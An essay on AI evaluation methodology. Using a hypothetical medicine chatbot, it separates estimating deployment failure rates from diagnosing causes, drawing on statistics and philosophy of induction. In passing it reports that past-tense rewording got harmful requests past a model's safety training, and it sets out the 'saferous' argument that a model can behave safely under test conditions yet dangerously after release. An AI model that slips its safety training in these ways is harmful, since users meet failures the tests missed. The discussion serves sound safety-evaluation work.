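# Inferring deployment-wide AI safety from sampled tests, and explaining why failures happen

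## Two questions about one test result

Before releasing an AI system, a developer tests it on a limited number of cases and uses the results to judge how it will behave after release. The tests usually cover far fewer cases than the system will go on to handle. A developer may examine a few thousand conversations, for example, and then release a chatbot that holds millions. When some of the tests go wrong, the developer needs to find out how often the same failure will happen after release and why it happened. These two questions need different evidence, and a developer can have a good answer to one while knowing almost nothing about the other. People tend to confuse them, partly because the same few failures raise both.

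In a hypothetical example, a company has built a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. The company runs 2,000 test conversations, and a pharmacist who reads the transcripts finds a wrong dose in four of them. How many of the next million conversations will contain a wrong dose? What caused the errors in these four?

### What the company is testing

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The model's input is called the prompt. Here, it consists of the patient's message and any instructions and documents the company attaches. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give the right dose on one run and the wrong dose on the next, even with the same prompt. Deployment means putting the system to real use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and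 colleagues, 2024) points out that there are degrees of deployment. A developer may let outsiders use a model only through the developer's own servers, or may publish the whole model for anyone to run.

No company could test every conversation in advance. Patients word the same question in endless ways, and the wording matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training. Checking is also slow. At five minutes per transcript, a pharmacist would need about 83,000 hours, or about forty working years, to read a million. So the company reads 2,000 and uses them to infer how the model behaves in the rest.

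Those 2,000 conversations are the sample. The target population is the set of conversations the company wants to draw a conclusion about, here the next million. The failure rate is the share of conversations that a stated scoring method judges to contain the failure.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. Its main advantage is that a developer can give the same test to many models. In red-teaming, people deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. Both produce percentages that are easy to mistake for failure rates in deployment. A physician-led red-teaming study, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), put 222 questions to four public chatbots and found between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. These rates are alarming, but they describe answers to those 222 questions, all of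 which asked for primary care advice. They would apply to patients' questions in general only if patients asked the same mix of questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which presents a benchmark of high-risk medical queries, describes it as a stress test and warns against treating a strong score as sufficient evidence of safety in real clinical use.

To make a decision from results like these, the company might write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence for that argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. For the chatbot, the objective might be a wrong-dose rate below 0.3%, the evidence the 2,000 transcripts, and the scope one version of the chatbot serving patients and parents in one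 country. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

### How often will it happen?

The best single estimate is the sample's failure rate, 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%. Over a million conversations, that comes to 2,000 wrong doses. But another 2,000 test conversations could well have contained two failures, or six, so the estimate needs a range. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, researchers have largely reported evaluation scores without one, as though the scores were exact.

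Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard method, which treats the test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's rate and the population's, is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.002 × 0.998 / 2,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction from the observed rate gives a 95% interval of about 0.00% to 0.40%.

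This formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which works better for a score of 65% than for a failure that occurred four times. It puts the lower end of the interval almost at zero, although a rate that low would hardly ever produce four failures. An exact binomial calculation avoids the problem by finding the true rates at which four failures would be unsurprising. At a true rate of 0.054%, a sample of 2,000 would contain four or more failures only about one time in forty. At 0.51%, it would contain four or fewer about one time in forty. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 0.05% to 0.5%, or about 500 to 5,000 wrong doses per million. If there had been no failures, the same method would give an upper limit on the rate, not a rate of zero. The estimate meets the company's objective of 0.3%, but the interval extends well above it, so the transcripts do not establish that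 the true rate meets the objective.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It holds if the company has defined the target population, the 2,000 conversations are representative of it and independent of one another, the scoring is sound, and the system stays the same.

The phrase "the next million conversations" doesn't specify the users, the languages or the app. A benchmark score can describe performance on a fixed list of test questions or on the wider universe of questions like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, explains that generalized accuracy has the wider interval because it has to allow for which questions happened to make the list. Even that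 wider universe may not match the questions patients ask. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explicitly states that a developer must say which population the evaluation represents and why that population is the right one for the intended use.

A sample is representative when each kind of use appears in it about as often as in the target population. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 test conversations gave the patient's weight in pounds, and all four wrong doses occurred in those 100, a rate of 4%. If real patients use pounds in 20% of conversations, against 5% in the test, the expected overall rate is 0.2 × 4% = 0.8%. That is 8,000 wrong doses in a million conversations, well above the top of the interval. Adding more test conversations with the same mix would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

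This difference between the cases tested and the cases met in deployment is a distribution shift, and the two sets of cases can have no overlap at all. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical models across two languages, warns that a developer may release a model as safe without having tested it in its users' language. The study covers only 128 responses, but the warning about coverage doesn't depend on sample size.

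Test conversations are not independent when several are versions of the same story. If the company wrote 200 patient stories and reworded each one ten times, and all four failures came from a single story, the result is closer to one failure than to four. Miller's correction for this clustering doubles the standard error in this case, from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. When he applied it to DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions on each passage, the standard error tripled.

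Scoring errors also matter more when failures are rare. A grader who wrongly flags one correct answer in a thousand will raise about two false alarms in 2,000 conversations, which would be half of everything the company found. Missed errors, by contrast, make the measured rate too low. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and identified the difficulty of getting raters to agree as one of two main obstacles to making benchmarks useful in practice. A wrong dose is easier to define than most harms, but someone still has to decide whether a rounded dose counts as an error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that a measured harm rate is not a property of the model alone. It can change with the scoring rule or the way prompts are chosen, even if the model stays the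 same.

Finally, the company must deploy the system it tested. Updating the model, changing its instructions, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware makes it a different system, and the 2,000 transcripts describe only the system before the change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists rapidly changing AI systems among the threats to applying a result beyond its study, and recommends that researchers specify the AI implementation their findings should apply to.

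### Why did it happen in these four?

Suppose one of the four transcripts concerns a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms). The correct dose of the medicine, which is invented like the rest of the example, is 15 milligrams per kilogram, so the child should get 300 milligrams. The chatbot answered 660 milligrams. The pharmacist notices that 660 is 44 × 15 and suspects that the chatbot treated pounds as kilograms. A colleague opens the leaflet the chatbot retrieved as its source and finds a misprint, "15 mg per pound". Following the leaflet correctly would also give 660. The other three transcripts also involve a weight in pounds and the misprinted leaflet.

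Both explanations predict the same answers, so examining the wrong answers will not distinguish them. Collecting more failures will not help either, as long as the pounds and the leaflet keep appearing together.

Changing the input will show why the chatbot failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the old idea behind this method, which is roughly that if one thing really causes another, changing the cause in the right way is a way of changing the effect. The philosopher Woodward (1997) built on this idea an account in which an explanation traces what would have been different had the factor been different. The company therefore reruns the conversation with the weight written as 20 kilograms and the misprinted leaflet left in place. If the chatbot's trouble was with units, it now multiplies 20 by 15 and gets the dose right. If the leaflet misled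 it, it converts 20 kilograms back into 44 pounds and answers 660 again. As a cross-check, the company can correct the leaflet and keep the weight in pounds.

| Input to the chatbot | Dose if it confuses the units | Dose if the leaflet misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| 44 pounds, misprinted leaflet (the original) | 660 mg | 660 mg |
| 20 kilograms, misprinted leaflet | 300 mg | 660 mg |
| 44 pounds, corrected leaflet | 660 mg | 300 mg |

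The results might match neither column. If each change on its own brings the dose down to 300, the failure required both factors together. If neither change does, the failure has a cause nobody has thought of yet.

Because replies vary from run to run, the company has to try each version many times. If the original prompt yields a wrong dose on three runs in ten, a single correct reply after the change is little evidence that the change made a difference, since the original prompt gives a correct reply seven times in ten. The change must also be "surgical", in the encyclopedia's word, meaning that it may affect the dose only through the factor under test. Writing "20 kg" in place of "44 lb" could lead the chatbot's document search to a different leaflet without the misprint. The dose would then be correct, and the company would wrongly conclude that the chatbot's arithmetic had caused the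 error. To avoid this, the company has to keep the leaflet the same when it changes the units.

All of this requires the full transcripts, which a bare score leaves out, but not a random sample. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for reading transcripts partly because one specific kind of failure can severely limit a system's usefulness even while its overall score rises. The reruns also don't require anyone to see inside the model. This helps because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. But the reruns explain the failure only in terms of the input. The company may find out that the misprint produced the wrong dose without finding out how the model weighed the leaflet against everything else it had learned about medicines.

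### Rate without cause, cause without rate

The company generalises from a sample when it uses 4 failures in 2,000 to estimate the failure rate in the next million, and infers a cause when it concludes from the four transcripts that a misprint was responsible. The practical difference is clear for the company, though philosophers dispute how deep it goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) notes that Gilbert Harman took induction to be a special type of inference to an explanation.

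Suppose the investigation stops after the pharmacist's count. The result is a rate of 0.2% with an interval around it, and both would be the same whether the cause was bad arithmetic or a bad leaflet. That is enough to decide whether to release the chatbot, or how many pharmacists to hire to check the answers. It is not enough to decide what to repair, because reprinting the leaflet would be wasted effort if the chatbot cannot handle pounds.

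Now suppose instead that the reruns point clearly to the leaflet as the cause. The company could have learned this from a single transcript, perhaps one found by a red team, without running a representative test. It would then know how to cause the failure but not how often it will happen in deployment. That depends on how often real patients' questions pull up the leaflet and how often the chatbot then follows the misprint. If the leaflet appears in 1% of conversations and misleads the chatbot in a fifth of those, the failure rate is 0.2%. If it appears in one conversation in 10,000 and misleads the chatbot equally often, the rate is 0.002%, even though the cause is the same.

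Repairing the fault does not establish a failure rate either. After correcting the leaflet, the company cannot remove the four failures from the record and report none in 2,000, because nobody has run the repaired chatbot on those 2,000 conversations. The correction may have changed other answers, and the original sample may have missed faults unrelated to leaflets. To estimate the repaired chatbot's failure rate, the company has to draw a new sample and count again.

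## Peirce's bag of beans: generalising from a sample and inferring a cause

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a bag of beans to separate the two inferences. His example has a rule (all the beans from this bag are white), a case (these beans are from this bag) and a result (these beans are white). Any two of these statements can serve as premises for the third.

| Argument | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
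|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans from this bag are white | These beans are from this bag | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag | These beans are white | All the beans from this bag are white |
| Hypothesis | All the beans from this bag are white | These beans are white | These beans are from this bag |

Only the deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. In the induction, someone takes a handful of beans from the bag, sees that they are all white, and concludes that the beans left in the bag are white too. The same reasoning works with proportions. If two thirds of a random handful are white, then probably about two thirds of the beans in the bag are white.

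To illustrate hypothesis, Peirce imagined walking into a room and finding several bags of different beans, with a handful of white beans on the table. After searching, he finds a bag that holds only white beans and guesses that the handful came from it. The guess would explain the handful, but it could easily be wrong, since another bag might also hold white beans.

Peirce would call the pharmacist's estimate of a 0.2% failure rate from 2,000 transcripts an induction, and the colleague's claim that the misprinted leaflet is to blame a hypothesis. He thought induction was much stronger, because in an induction we conclude only that unseen cases resemble the ones we have seen. In a hypothesis we often conclude something that nobody has observed or could observe, as when a geologist finds fossil fish far inland and infers that the sea once covered the land.

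More data also affects the two inferences differently. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Peirce takes a handful from a bag of coffee, finds that one bean in ten is of a certain type, and infers the same ratio for the whole bag, assuming the handful is a fair sample. He adds that if the ratio is wrong, more sampling of the same kind will correct it. But if two of the bags in the earlier example hold only white beans, examining the handful on the table more closely will never show which one it came from.

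Peirce was inconsistent about how separate the inferences were. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he said that his early papers, including the one from 1878, had correctly described their "absolute disparateness", but that he had later lost sight of it while concentrating on induction. By 1910 he was more critical of his early work, and wrote that he had more or less mixed up hypothesis and induction in almost everything he printed before 1900.

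### Harman's case for a single inference

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that Peirce's induction is a form of what Peirce called hypothesis. His paper introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation", which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. A detective who concludes that the butler committed the crime reasons this way, and so does a physicist who infers from experimental data that atoms exist.

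Harman's argument starts from the fact that generalising from a sample is sometimes reasonable and sometimes not, even when the inferences have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives two examples. Seeing that one passenger on a bus is moving north is enough to establish that everyone on the bus is. But if the first ten passengers all have birthdays on prime-numbered days of the month, nobody would conclude that the eleventh does too.

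Harman thought that inductive logic could not give a good account of when a person may conclude that all A's are B's, and that he could. His answer was that a person may do so when this is a better hypothesis, given all the evidence, than its rivals, such as that someone has rigged the sample. By "better" he meant such things as simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, though he left open exactly what these amount to.

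The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* applies the idea to statistics. The question becomes why the sample has a certain property. One answer is that the whole population has it, and the obvious rival explanation is chance. For example, the author gets three charity calls early one evening and suspects a big fundraising drive, but three calls are so few that chance is at least as plausible.

On this view, the company with the chatbot was already comparing explanations when it estimated its failure rate. Four wrong doses in 2,000 might reflect a rate near 0.2% among all patients' conversations. They might also reflect a lucky sample, a test set with too few weights in pounds, or a tired pharmacist's mistakes. The company can trust its estimate only as far as it can rule out these other explanations.

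Harman's second argument involves a misprint. Someone who learns a fact from a reference book relies on the words being there because an expert believed them. If the words are a printer's error that happens to be true, the reader has a true belief but doesn't know the fact. A correlation between what is printed in books and what is true leaves out the expert's belief.

The chatbot can be right by accident in the same way. Suppose that it confuses units, that the leaflet has the misprint "15 mg per pound", and that a parent gives a child's weight as 20 kilograms. The chatbot multiplies 20 by 15 and answers 300 milligrams, which is correct because the two faults cancel out. The pharmacist rightly counts this as a success. If the company then fixes the chatbot's unit confusion but not the misprint, the chatbot will convert 20 kilograms to 44 pounds and answer the same question with 660 milligrams.

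### Ravens, fires and footprints

Robert Ennis objected in 1968 that a generalisation is a poor explanation of its own instances. The fact that all ravens are black hardly explains why the ravens someone saw were black. Weintraub (2012), in *Induction and inference to the best explanation*, agrees about the ravens. A proper explanation of their colour would perhaps involve genes, and people had good evidence that ravens are black before anyone knew about genes. So people can generalise soundly without knowing why the generalisation holds.

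Weintraub nevertheless agrees with Harman. She thinks the generalisation does explain why the observer met only black ravens. A rival hypothesis is that ravens of other colours exist but only black ones visit the places people go. This would explain the observation just as well, but she rejects it as less probable.

Her distinction between explaining the sample and explaining the failures in it seems right, and it removes much of the conflict. A rate of 0.2% among all conversations helps to explain why the pharmacist found about four wrong doses in 2,000, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot answered 660.

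Weintraub also shows how people use explanations to decide what counts as an observation. People often see a fire from far away and feel no heat, but they do not treat this as evidence against fire being hot, because the distance explains it. But someone who eats cheese and gets no migraine has a real counterexample to "cheese always gives me a migraine", because a migraine has to be felt.

A tester faces the same decision. If 100 of the 2,000 conversations break off before the chatbot names a dose, the company should not count them as correct answers. Whether it can leave them out depends on why they broke off. If the server crashed at random, leaving them out would do little harm to the estimate. But if the chatbot tends to stall on difficult calculations, the missing conversations are the ones most likely to have gone wrong.

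Generalising may need even less than Weintraub supposes. *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* defends it with the example of a barrel holding equal numbers of blue, yellow and black balls. The vast majority of possible samples of 1,000 balls have roughly the same proportions as the barrel. If the barrel is large, about 95% of all such samples are between 30% and 36% blue. So unless the draw is very unlucky, the sample will resemble the barrel, whatever made the balls blue.

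This works only if there is no reason to think the sample is untypical, and Harman could reply that checking for such reasons amounts to ruling out rival explanations. A tester can avoid some of this argument by drawing the test conversations at random from real ones, which prevents a rigged sample before anyone has seen a result. The word "roughly" also needs care when failures are rare. Rates of 0.2% and 0.4% are close as proportions of the beans in a barrel, but over a million conversations they differ by 2,000 wrong doses.

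Fumerton (1980), in *Induction and Reasoning to the Best Explanation*, reverses Harman's claim and tries to reduce explanation to generalisation. In his example, someone sees footprints on a beach and infers that a man walked there. One could infer in the same way that a cow wearing shoes walked there, or Jimmy Carter, the US president at the time, since either would also have left footprints. All three arguments have true premises and the same form, but only the first is normally any good. Fumerton argues that it relies on an unstated premise, that men made the footprints in the vast majority of known cases. With this premise added, the argument is an ordinary generalisation from past cases.

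For the company, this would mean keeping records of the failures it diagnoses. If unit errors caused nine in ten of the wrong doses it has diagnosed, the next wrong dose probably has the same cause, so that is a sensible place to start an investigation. However, someone must already have diagnosed the earlier failures, and a new system has no such record. Weintraub points out that Fumerton never discusses Harman's detective example. A fingerprint, a motive and a missing alibi may well point to the butler even if no earlier case combined them.

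### The best of a bad lot

Peter Lipton developed inference to the best explanation more fully than anyone before him. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science* (Walker, 2008) describes his version as a two-stage process in which people generate candidate explanations and then select one. Lipton distinguished how likely an explanation is to be true from how "lovely" it is, meaning how much understanding it would provide if it were true. His central claim is that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. Without this claim, the advice to infer the best explanation would only mean inferring the most probable one, which is not much help.

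Lipton used the name "Voltaire's objection" for the question of why the world should favour lovely explanations. Walker defends the theory but finds Lipton's answer inadequate. The chatbot example doesn't help much either. A single slip over units would account for all four wrong doses to the milligram, and so would a single misprint, so at least one of these two lovely explanations is unnecessary.

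Bas van Fraassen's 1989 objection is more worrying in practice. People can only choose among the explanations they have thought of, and if the true one is missing, they choose the best of a bad lot. Suppose the chatbot normally sends weights to a separate conversion program, which was offline during the tests. Nobody at the company thinks of this, so when they rerun the conversation in kilograms and get 300 milligrams, they rule out the leaflet and spend a month retraining the model to handle units. They chose the better of their two explanations, but the failure happened because the conversion program was offline.

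This objection applies less to an estimated failure rate. The true rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so all the candidates are known from the start. However, we can't list in advance every way the sample could mislead.

Even listing the rivals is difficult. Harman later wrote in *Competition for Evidential Support* that how to determine which hypotheses compete is an unsolved problem, since competing hypotheses need not contradict each other. For example, the chatbot may both confuse units and have a bad leaflet. Scientists also do not always survey the rivals before drawing a conclusion. Kenneth Aizawa observes in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* that scientists sometimes respond to a new rival by agreeing that it is a good point and planning another experiment.

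The philosopher of science John Norton thinks it is a mistake to search for a universal form of inference. It is reasonable to infer that all men are mortal from the fact that some are, but not that all men are Greeks from the fact that some are. The two inferences have the same form, so something else must justify the first. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that background facts justify it, and that these facts differ from one subject to another.

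Norton examined well-known scientific cases to find what feature of a good explanation makes it probable, but did not find one. Support for the favoured theory repeatedly came from the weaknesses of its competitors. He therefore divides the inference into two steps. The first is preferring one theory to another, which is often easy to justify because the other contradicts the evidence or needs extra assumptions that have no support. The second is committing to the preferred theory, which also requires believing that there is no better theory yet to be thought of. Scientists often leave this second step unstated.

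He also complains that philosophers rely too heavily on examples such as bootprints in snow, where the obvious explanation has no serious rival. Such examples make the inference look safer than it is. A wrong answer from a language model has many possible causes, so inferring any one of them is less certain.

The background facts also need evidence, which comes from other inferences. This is a bigger problem for a philosopher who wants to justify induction in general than for a tester, whose background facts are ordinary, such as how the company selected the conversations and which version of the chatbot it ran. Whether these facts still support the inference under new conditions is a separate problem, which Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction makes more serious.

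### Mill's method and the choice of contrast

The classic procedure for eliminating a rival explanation is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, set out in *A System of Logic* (1843). It compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If an effect occurs in only one of them, the respect in which they differ is the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause.

The company's reruns follow this method. Mill's phrase "indispensable part" covers the case where the error occurs only with both the pounds and the misprint. In that case, a company that tried only one change could mistake part of the cause for the whole.

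Mill's method in its simple form also assumes that the same circumstances always produce the same result, which is not true of the chatbot. If a prompt fails on three runs in ten, a change that had no effect would still be followed by ten correct answers in a row about 3% of the time, and by twenty in a row less than 0.1% of the time.

What counts as the cause also depends on the question. Lipton, among others, held that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that the answer should cite a difference between the two. If the reruns point to the leaflet, the misprint explains why the chatbot answered 660 milligrams rather than 300. It doesn't explain why the chatbot gave a dose rather than telling the parent to ask a pharmacist, because a correct leaflet would also have led to a dose. The company's instructions may explain that. If the chatbot answers 660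 on one run and 300 on the next with an identical prompt, the input contains no difference to cite. We can then only attribute the different answers to chance and, as Weintraub says in discussing samples, saying that something happened by chance doesn't explain it.

Lipton's main historical example was Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s who wanted to know why women died of childbed fever much more often in one maternity ward than in the ward next to it. The weather and the city's air couldn't explain the difference, because the two wards shared them. Medical students came to the first ward from the autopsy room, whereas midwives staffed the second. Semmelweis made the students wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths in the first ward fell to about the level of the second.

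### One failure and the failure rate

Semmelweis had explained why the two wards' death rates differed, but not why any particular woman died. Women in the second ward caught the fever too. "Dirty hands cause childbed fever" is a general causal claim, and "dirty hands caused this woman's fever" is a singular one.

People easily confuse generalising from a sample with inferring a cause. David Hume did so in a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He first calls a cause something that is followed by its effect in all similar cases. He then adds, as though he were only rephrasing, that without the cause the effect would never have existed. That is a claim about what would have happened on one occasion rather than about a regularity.

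Suppose the company switches weights between pounds and kilograms at random and finds 4 wrong doses per 1,000 conversations in pounds, against 1 per 1,000 in kilograms. This is good evidence that pounds raise the failure rate. The company would expect about 400 wrong doses in 100,000 conversations in pounds, and about 100 if the same conversations had used kilograms, so pounds account for roughly 300 extra failures. It can't tell from these figures whether a particular failure was one of the extra 300. To investigate that, it has to go back to that conversation and vary it.

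The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Something can cause an individual failure while making failures less common overall. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong dose in 1% of conversations without its leaflets and in 0.2% with them. Even if a misprint in a leaflet caused all four failures, a company that responded by switching the leaflets off would go from about four wrong doses in 2,000 conversations to about twenty.

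### A rate and no cause

The company may have its 0.2% estimate without knowing why the four failures happened. Harman and Weintraub would let it use the estimate once it had ruled out the other explanations of the sample, and they have no reason to require an explanation of the wrong doses themselves. Norton would ask for the facts that make the 2,000 conversations a good guide to the rest, which in practice means many of the same checks. On Fumerton's view, the estimate is the more basic kind of knowledge, and the company can't infer the cause of these failures because it lacks a record of past ones. Van Fraassen's argument gives the company a reason to leave the cause open for now rather than accept the best suggestion from a short list.

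Not knowing the cause does limit how the company can use the estimate. If it knew the misprint was the cause, it could work out what would happen if more patients asked about that medicine, or search its other leaflets for the same error. Without that knowledge, it cannot tell which changes in its patients or documents would matter.

If the company looks for a cause, Peirce's rules for testing a hypothesis are still good advice. He wanted the investigator to state the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that would test it, to choose its predictions at random rather than pick ones it was already known to get right, and to record the misses along with the hits. The misprint hypothesis came from the four failed transcripts, so rerunning them would be a weak test, though the company may be tempted to do it with so few failures to study. A harder test would be to put the misprinted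 leaflet into conversations nobody has looked at yet and predict beforehand which doses will come out wrong.

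## Goodman's grue: why past tests may not carry over to new conditions

Two generalisations of the same form can differ greatly in strength, as with the bus passengers and the prime-numbered birthdays. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder by showing that the same observations can fit two generalisations with conflicting predictions.

To do this, he invented a colour word. For some future time T, an object is "grue" if someone examines it before T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and since all of them were examined before T, they are all grue too. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalisation implies that an emerald first examined after T will be green, and the second implies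 that it will be blue.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before T and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before T, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem artificial to them.

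Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more successful predictions than "grue". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that this measure is crude and would stop science from confirming anything stated in new terms. Entrenchment doesn't help an AI tester much either, because "safe" is well entrenched mostly through predictions about things like bridges and medicines rather than AI systems.

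Norton's view that background facts justify an induction is more useful here. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he describes a chemist who prepares a new salt, looks at one sample, and reports the crystal system of the salt in general. The chemist would not generalise the crystal's exact shape. Table salt normally forms cubes, but it can form octahedra when urea is present, and both shapes belong to the same crystal system. Chemists know which property will carry over because they know about crystals. Someone who had only seen table salt form without urea might reasonably have expected it always to form cubes.

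### "Safe" and "saferous"

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) applies the riddle to AI. Let E be any condition that holds throughout a model's training but not after its release. The paper defines "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. A developer who trains a model on safe responses has therefore also trained it on saferous ones, and if its responses remain saferous after release, they will be dangerous.

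They make this argument about training, but it applies equally to tests. If E holds in all of a company's test conversations, a safe chatbot and a saferous one will both produce clean results. Running ten times as many conversations won't tell them apart if E holds in the new ones too.

Saferous software is much less far-fetched than grue emeralds. Nobody knows of anything that would make the unexamined emeralds blue, but a chatbot that mistakes pounds for kilograms gives correct doses only as long as everyone writes in kilograms. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training, can be seen as changing such a condition. The past-tense rewording mentioned earlier is an example.

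### Counting the patterns that fit

Suppose patients ask five kinds of question, and the chatbot answers each kind either always safely or always unsafely. That allows 2⁵ = 32 patterns. The company tests three kinds and finds all three safe, which leaves four patterns. The fourth kind is safe in two of these and unsafe in the other two. If the company treats all the patterns as equally likely, the probability that the fourth kind is safe is one half both before and after the tests.

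In general, suppose there are n inputs with k possible outputs each, and someone has observed the outputs for m of the inputs. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ patterns still fit the observations. For any unobserved input, each possible output appears in kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these patterns, or one in k. This is a simple version of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that a learning method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

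Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18. An unknown rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. Most people would guess that the rule leaves every number alone, which gives 0. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits because the product is zero at all three observed numbers, but it turns 0 into 9.

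The past success of simple rules can't by itself justify preferring them, because learning from past problems which rules to prefer is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. However many past problems someone has solved, every possible rule for the next one still fits the record. This also undermines Goodman's appeal to entrenchment, which relies on a record of past predictions. Nobody thinks all the patterns are equally likely, but the theorem shows that the reason for preferring some of them can't come from the data alone.

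Their answer is to prefer accessible predictions, meaning those that a short program could produce from information people already have. They formalise this with Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that combines the predictions of all possible computer programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. In their version, the programs can also look up existing information. They prove that a rival predictor can do substantially better only if its code already contains additional information about the data, which nobody can create from nothing.

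A preference for short programs gives good reason to dismiss arbitrary conditions like Goodman's T. For example, the hypothesis that a chatbot is safe until conversation 700,001 and dangerous from then on has to single out one conversation in a million. That takes about 20 bits, which reduces its weight by a factor of about a million. However, "safe while weights are in kilograms" needs no such arbitrary number, so the preference gives much less reason to dismiss conditions like this, which are the ones a developer should worry about most.

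The result has other limits. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The theorem guarantees only that no realistic alternative would predict much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. It applies to log loss, a scoring rule for probability forecasts, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that it fails when the score is the number of wrong yes-or-no predictions. Deciding whether to release a model is closer to a yes-or-no prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues leave a rigorous application to AI safety for future work.

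### Deming's two kinds of study

The company can avoid Goodman's problem for conversations that have already taken place, because it can sample them at random, which it can't do with next year's conversations. Suppose it draws 2,000 at random from a million finished conversations. If some condition caused wrong doses in the million, the affected conversations were as likely as any others to enter the sample. The usual 95% interval is therefore valid whatever the pattern of failures.

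The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought this difference was fundamental. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), he called a study enumerative if its purpose is to describe an existing collection of things, such as a shipload of ore that a buyer has to price. He called a study analytic if its purpose is to improve the future results of a process, as when farmers compare two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant. Provost's *Analytical studies* (2011) applies the same distinction to improving health care.

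Deming tells them apart by asking whether examining everything would answer the question. Assaying all the ore on a ship would show what the ship is carrying, apart from assay errors. Weighing every grain of last year's wheat would not show which variety will do better next year. Likewise, reading all million of last month's transcripts would give the company that month's failure rate, but not next month's.

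Sampling error formulas apply only to the enumerative question. Deming argued that the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study is impossible to compute, because nobody can collect enough data to predict future conditions or how the process will perform in them. He accepted that a randomised comparison of two drugs in one clinic can show, with a calculable chance of error, that they differ there. Applying the result to other patients requires knowledge of medicine.

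One of Deming's examples is a letter from a large airline, which assured him that nine new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. He asked how past tests could cover every condition the aircraft would meet in the future. He resolved to make engineers specify in advance the range of stress in their tests, and explain that the results would be valid only within that range. In another case, two years of tests on a railway showed that the length of a train had little to do with how heavily workers loaded each car with iron ore. This result was useful because the engineers were confident that the relationship would continue, which statistical theory could not have established.

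An enumerative study should nearly always use a random sample, but for an analytic study Deming thought it could be wise to start with widely different climates or the most severe cases of a disease. A company about to offer its chatbot abroad may therefore learn more from a few hundred conversations in unfamiliar units and languages than from another 2,000 in the usual mix.

### Which failure rate applies?

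Even if the chatbot doesn't change, its failure rate depends on which conversations are counted. In the earlier example, it gave a wrong dose in 0.2% of all test conversations and in 4% of the 100 that gave weights in pounds. Suppose that ten of those 100 were about babies, and the chatbot gave no wrong doses in those ten. If a parent now types in a baby's weight in pounds, the conversation belongs to all three groups, so the risk could be estimated as 0.2%, 4% or zero.

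Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain less data, and ten conversations without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 30%.

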